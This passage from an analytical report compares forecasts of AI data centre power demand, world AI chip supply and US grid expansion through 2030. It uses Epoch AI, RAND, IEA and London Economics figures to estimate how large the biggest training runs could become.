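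The ranking changes quickly. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), dated 6 November, still listed New Carlisle first and put Colossus 2, in Memphis, at 946 MW. On 29 November Elon Musk said that a new link to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federally owned utility, would add almost 1 GW to Colossus 2. The Daily Memphian's *SpacesXSI connected to the TVA grid* confirms the connection, but TVA has not said how much power it will provide, and its last documented approval was for more than 100 MW, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026).

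In *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, published in late 2025, Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to pass 1 GW, including overheads, in February 2026 and Prometheus to pass it in May. Colossus 2 almost certainly missed its date, because in April it had well under half its present computing power. Prometheus may still be short of 1 GW.

A large site also may not use all its computing power for a single training run. The buildings that Epoch AI groups as one data centre may not share a network, and Colossus 2 serves Anthropic as well as its owner. This helps explain how the largest site could grow faster than the trend while Grok 4 remained the largest known training run.

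The record for power at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, which is faster than in the period Pilz and colleagues studied. Construction plans suggest that the largest site will at least keep up with their 2025 projection until 2028. They projected 2 GW for June 2028. Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, the largest site that Epoch AI tracks, should have 2,263 MW for computing by the second quarter of 2028, or about 2.7 GW with overheads.

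From there the largest site would have to more than triple in two years to reach 9 GW. No site on Epoch's list is planned to reach even a third of that, though Meta has talked about eventually expanding its Hyperion campus in Louisiana to 5 GW. But the list includes only projects already under construction, and the biggest sites have gone from empty land to operation in less than two years. At that speed, a developer could start building as late as mid-2028 and still open a campus by June 2030, if it could secure the electricity.

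## Worldwide chip supply and electricity demand

Even a 9 GW campus would hold only a small part of the world's AI chips if production keeps growing at its recent pace. In *AI's Power Requirements Under Exponential Growth*, a RAND report from January 2025, Konstantin Pilz, Yusuf Mahmood and Heim extrapolated the growth in AI chip supply to estimate the power that all AI data centres would need, and the growth in training compute to estimate the power needed for the largest single training run.

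TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025* reprints their main results. AI data centres could need 10 GW of extra capacity in 2025, 68 GW in total by 2027 and 327 GW by 2030. Global data centre capacity for all uses, including AI, was 88 GW in 2022. A single training run could need 1 GW at one location by 2028 and 8 GW by 2030. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations telecommunications agency ITU, adds the starting point for these projections, a total of about 21 GW in 2025.

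### From chips to gigawatts

Converting a number of chips into a power requirement takes two multiplications:

power = number of chips × rated power per chip × overhead.

A chip's rated power is roughly the most it can draw continuously. The servers, network equipment and cooling around it bring the total to about twice that, according to the documentation for Epoch AI's public database *AI Chip Sales*. A million Nvidia H100s, rated at 700 watts each, would therefore need about 1.4 GW.

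To rise from 21 GW in 2025 to 327 GW in 2030, power demand must grow about 1.7 times per year. If energy efficiency also improves 1.34 times per year, as it has in leading supercomputers, the world's AI computing capacity must grow about 2.3 times per year. Epoch AI found that the capacity added each quarter has grown slightly faster than that, about 2.5 times per year since 2024, down from roughly 6 times in 2023. It also found some signs of further slowing, but they were not statistically significant.

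The absolute figures also fit so far. In early 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s, drawing over 10 GW before overheads. Doubling that gives more than 20 GW, close to the 21 GW in the RAND report. Computing capacity then grew 2.6 times in a year, according to Epoch AI. Dividing that growth by the efficiency gain of 1.34 gives a total of about 39 GW in late 2026, close to the 38 GW on a smooth path between the RAND figures for 2025 and 2027. This check is rough because it counts all the chips that suppliers have delivered, and some are not yet in a data centre.

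Pilz, Mahmood and Heim's 327 GW figure depends on chip supply continuing to grow exponentially, and their 8 GW figure depends on training compute doing the same. They cautioned that the electricity might not arrive in time, because grid connections took four to seven years in important regions such as Virginia, new transmission lines needed permits from several states, and companies' environmental commitments ruled out some of the most easily obtained power sources. They warned that US companies might build abroad instead. The 327 GW is therefore best read as the power the chips would need, whether or not it can be supplied.

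### Why other forecasts are lower

If AI data centres drew 327 GW all year, they would use about 2,900 terawatt-hours (TWh). In its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026, the International Energy Agency projects that all data centres together will use about 1,000 TWh in 2030.

Much of this gap comes from comparing capacity with energy use. Data centres rarely draw all the power they could. They used about 415 TWh in 2024, according to *The Environmental Impact of AI Servers and Sustainable Solutions* (2026). The IEA estimated their installed capacity that year at about 97 GW, which would have used 850 TWh running at full power all year. At the same average load of about one half, 327 GW would use 1,400 TWh. AI data centres may well run at a higher average load, so the true figure would lie between 1,400 and 2,900 TWh.

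The rest of the gap is a real disagreement about growth. The IEA expects electricity use by data centres to grow about 15 per cent per year. It attributes about three quarters of the increase to AI, which adds nearly 400 TWh of demand between 2025 and 2030. Data centres running at half load would need about 90 GW of new capacity to use that much electricity, while the RAND extrapolation adds about 306 GW. The IEA's projection is based on governments' stated policies and allows for slow grid connections and equipment shortages. Heim and his co-authors asked what would happen if chip supply kept growing regardless.

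Forecasts for the United States are lower too. Since 2022 the country has received 72 per cent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, and the same share of 327 GW would be about 235 GW. EPRI and Epoch AI estimated that American AI data centres needed 5 GW in 2025 and could need more than 50 GW by 2030, as Huq (2025) reported for S&P Global. In the most aggressive scenario of *The AI Power Surge*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, AI adds 83.7 GW to the US grid by 2030.

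Most of the difference from EPRI's estimate comes from the starting figure for 2025. Seventy-two per cent of RAND's 2025 figure is 15 GW, three times EPRI's 5 GW. The forecasts differ less on growth to 2030, which is sixteenfold in RAND's and at least tenfold in EPRI's. The chip counts support the higher starting figure, though part of the difference may be due to timing, because EPRI published in August and many of the year's chips arrived later.

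### Can factories make enough chips?

The strongest published case against such large numbers concerns chip supply. In *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (July 2025), the consultancy London Economics International compared the demand forecasts of American utilities and grid operators with the number of chips the world could make. The Southern Environmental Law Center, an environmental group, commissioned the work. The paper does not discuss the RAND report, but its argument would count even more heavily against that report's figure of 327 GW.

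The consultancy added up forecasts covering 77 per cent of the US power sector and found that data centre demand would rise by 57 GW between 2025 and 2030. It divided that increase by the power needed per AI chip, including storage, networking and cooling, which it estimated at about 1,500 watts in 2025 and 1,750 watts in 2030. This gave an average of 5.8 million additional chips per year for the United States alone.

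London Economics estimated chip supply by starting from the 3.85 million data centre chips that Nvidia, AMD and Intel shipped in 2023 and applying growth rates from the wider semiconductor industry: 19 per cent in 2024, 11 per cent in 2025, 10 per cent per year until 2028 and 7.6 per cent after that. At those rates, production would reach 7.9 million chips in 2030. Six years of output could support only 63 GW worldwide, so meeting the American forecasts would require more than 90 per cent of all new AI chips. The RAND extrapolation adds about 316 GW over the same six years, five times what London Economics thought chip production could support.

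Two years of production data are now available to test this. The table compares Epoch AI's estimates with the results of applying the consultancy's growth rates to its 2023 figure.

| Year | London Economics, worldwide | Nvidia | Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5.1 million | 4.5 million | 0.8 million |
| 2026 | 5.6 million | 5.9 million | 1.5 million |

The projection was only a little low for 2025, but it is clearly too low for 2026, when Nvidia alone should exceed it. Google's chip partner Broadcom also shipped about 800,000 TPU chips in the third quarter, 65 per cent more than in the second, according to Epoch AI. Adding those two quarters to the Nvidia and Huawei figures gives about 8.7 million chips, more than London Economics expected from the whole world in 2030, even without Amazon's and AMD's chips. Chip counts vary with what is included. In a letter, the House Select Committee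 on the CCP (2025), a congressional panel on China, put American companies' deployments in 2025 at around 14 million AI chips, about three times Nvidia's sales.

Counting chips also understates the growth, because the chips are getting bigger. Nvidia's Blackwell processors join two large pieces of silicon in one package. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's 5.9 million chips in 2026 to have the computing power of 23 million H100s, or nearly four H100s per chip. London Economics assumed that the silicon in each chip would stay the same size and draw about 3 per cent more power each year.

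AI chip production can grow faster than the semiconductor industry because manufacturers can give AI chips a larger share of existing factories. The underlying mistake was to assume that the two had to grow at the same pace. According to Epoch AI, the limits on AI chip production in 2025 were advanced packaging, which joins the parts of a chip together, and high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory beside the processor. Manufacturing the processors themselves was not the bottleneck. CSIS also judged that the industry could overcome limits on chip production.

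London Economics' argument about the utilities was stronger. Developers often ask several utilities to supply the same planned data centre, and the utilities have little reason to be sceptical, since they profit from building more. But this doesn't affect the RAND extrapolation, which starts from chips instead of connection requests.

Supply can keep growing at its present rate until 2030 only if packaging, memory and spending all expand together for four more years, and none of this evidence shows that they can. The supercomputer projection put the cost of a 9 GW campus at about $290 billion, including buildings. At that price, going from 38 GW at the end of 2026 to 327 GW would cost about $9 trillion, or $2.3 trillion per year. In 2026 the industry was spending at a rate of about $1 trillion per year. Money therefore looks like a more serious obstacle than chip manufacturing capacity.

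### Heim on Chinese chip production

Heim's public estimates of chip production mostly concern China. In August 2025 he estimated that Huawei would make 200,000 Ascend AI chips that year, compared with the 700,000 to 1 million H20s that Nvidia was sending to China, according to TBPN Digest's *Lennart Heim on the Nvidia-Huawei gap* (2025). The US Commerce Department also gave 200,000, as an upper limit, but the House Select Committee on the CCP noted that this covered only chips Huawei could make domestically. Epoch AI later estimated Huawei's total output for 2025 at 800,000. Foreign parts probably explain most of the difference. Heim and the research firm SemiAnalysis both estimated that Huawei illicitly obtained about 3 million processor dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC in 2024, enough for 1.4 to 1.5 million of its best chips, according to 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp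 up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*. Heim's figure was therefore far too low for all Ascend chips, though it may have been about right for those China could make unaided. His broader point, that Huawei was far behind, has held up well. Epoch AI expects Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 to provide less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's. In testimony to the US Senate, Feith (2026) cited an estimate of 1 to 2 per cent of American output.

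### Where the electricity could come from

If the United States keeps receiving 72 per cent of the world's AI compute, it would account for about 220 GW of the 306 GW that the RAND extrapolation adds between 2025 and 2030. *Possible Options for Unlocking and Securing U.S. Energy for AI Production* (Mahmood, Byrd and colleagues, 2025), which Heim co-wrote with four others, advised the US government on which measures to take first to increase the power supply.

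RAND's *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI* (2026) considers 66 barriers to expanding the power supply and selects 17 that the federal government could help remove by 2030. It estimates that reforms could make another 92 to 297 GW of capacity available.

| Area of reform | Additional US capacity by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Connecting power plants to the grid | 65 to 130 GW |
| Backup and on-site generation | 11 to 106 GW |
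| Permits | 16 to 54 GW |
| Better use of transmission lines | 0 to 7 GW or more |

The 220 GW falls inside this range, but AI would have to take most of the new capacity, which other users also need. Much of the upper end comes from backup and on-site generators, which would mainly relieve the grid in emergencies. Without them, the range is 81 to 191 GW, which falls short of 220 GW even if every other reform succeeds. That lower range would still cover the most aggressive CSIS scenario in all but the worst case.

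If a grid connection still takes four to seven years, a developer who applies at the end of 2026 will be connected between the end of 2030 and the end of 2033. Most of the grid power for 2030 must therefore come from projects already in the queue or projects connected through faster procedures. More efficient chips would reduce the power needed. Nvidia claims that its new Rubin generation delivers 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as Blackwell. If data centres achieve even half of that in practice, the same growth in computing capacity would need much less than 327 GW.

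### How much of the supply goes to training

A larger world supply of chips does not necessarily lead to larger training runs. Even in the RAND extrapolation, the largest run of 2030 draws 8 GW out of 327 GW, or about 2.5 per cent. Most of the rest would go to smaller runs, experiments and inference (running models that are already trained). ITU notes that training runs currently use a small share of AI's energy and that inference uses more.

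The supply is also divided among many companies. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. A developer also does not use most of its share for final training runs. According to *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to neither final training runs nor inference.

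Some chips are poorly suited to training. Epoch AI expects half of Huawei's Ascend chips in 2026 to be a version designed for prefill, the stage of inference when a system processes the user's request. Huawei gave this version slower memory because high-bandwidth memory was scarce.

Chips elsewhere are also improving faster for inference than for plain arithmetic. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that the world's capacity for agentic inference, in which models carry out tasks of many steps, had grown 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6 times. The larger figure comes from an index that includes memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. The index measures what the hardware could do and doesn't show how companies divide it between training and inference. Developers could serve the same customers with fewer chips and use the rest for training. They could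 also sell far more inference, which seems likely while their revenue is growing so fast.

The scale of the world's supply shows how much depends on this choice. At the start of 2026, 15 million H100s running for 100 days at 40 per cent utilisation could have performed

(15 × 10⁶) × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

That already equals the 2022 median projection for the largest training run of 2030. Grok 4, the largest known run, took about 1 per cent as much compute. If the largest run grew 4 to 5 times per year from the start of 2026 and the world's supply of AI chips grew 2.5 times per year, one run at the end of 2030 would need between a tenth and a third of all AI chips for 100 days. A developer with the share of chips that OpenAI had at the end of 2025 would need most or all of its chips for the smaller of these runs and could not do the larger one. Training compute is therefore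 likely to keep growing at its old pace through 2030 only if the leading companies gain a much larger share of the chips.
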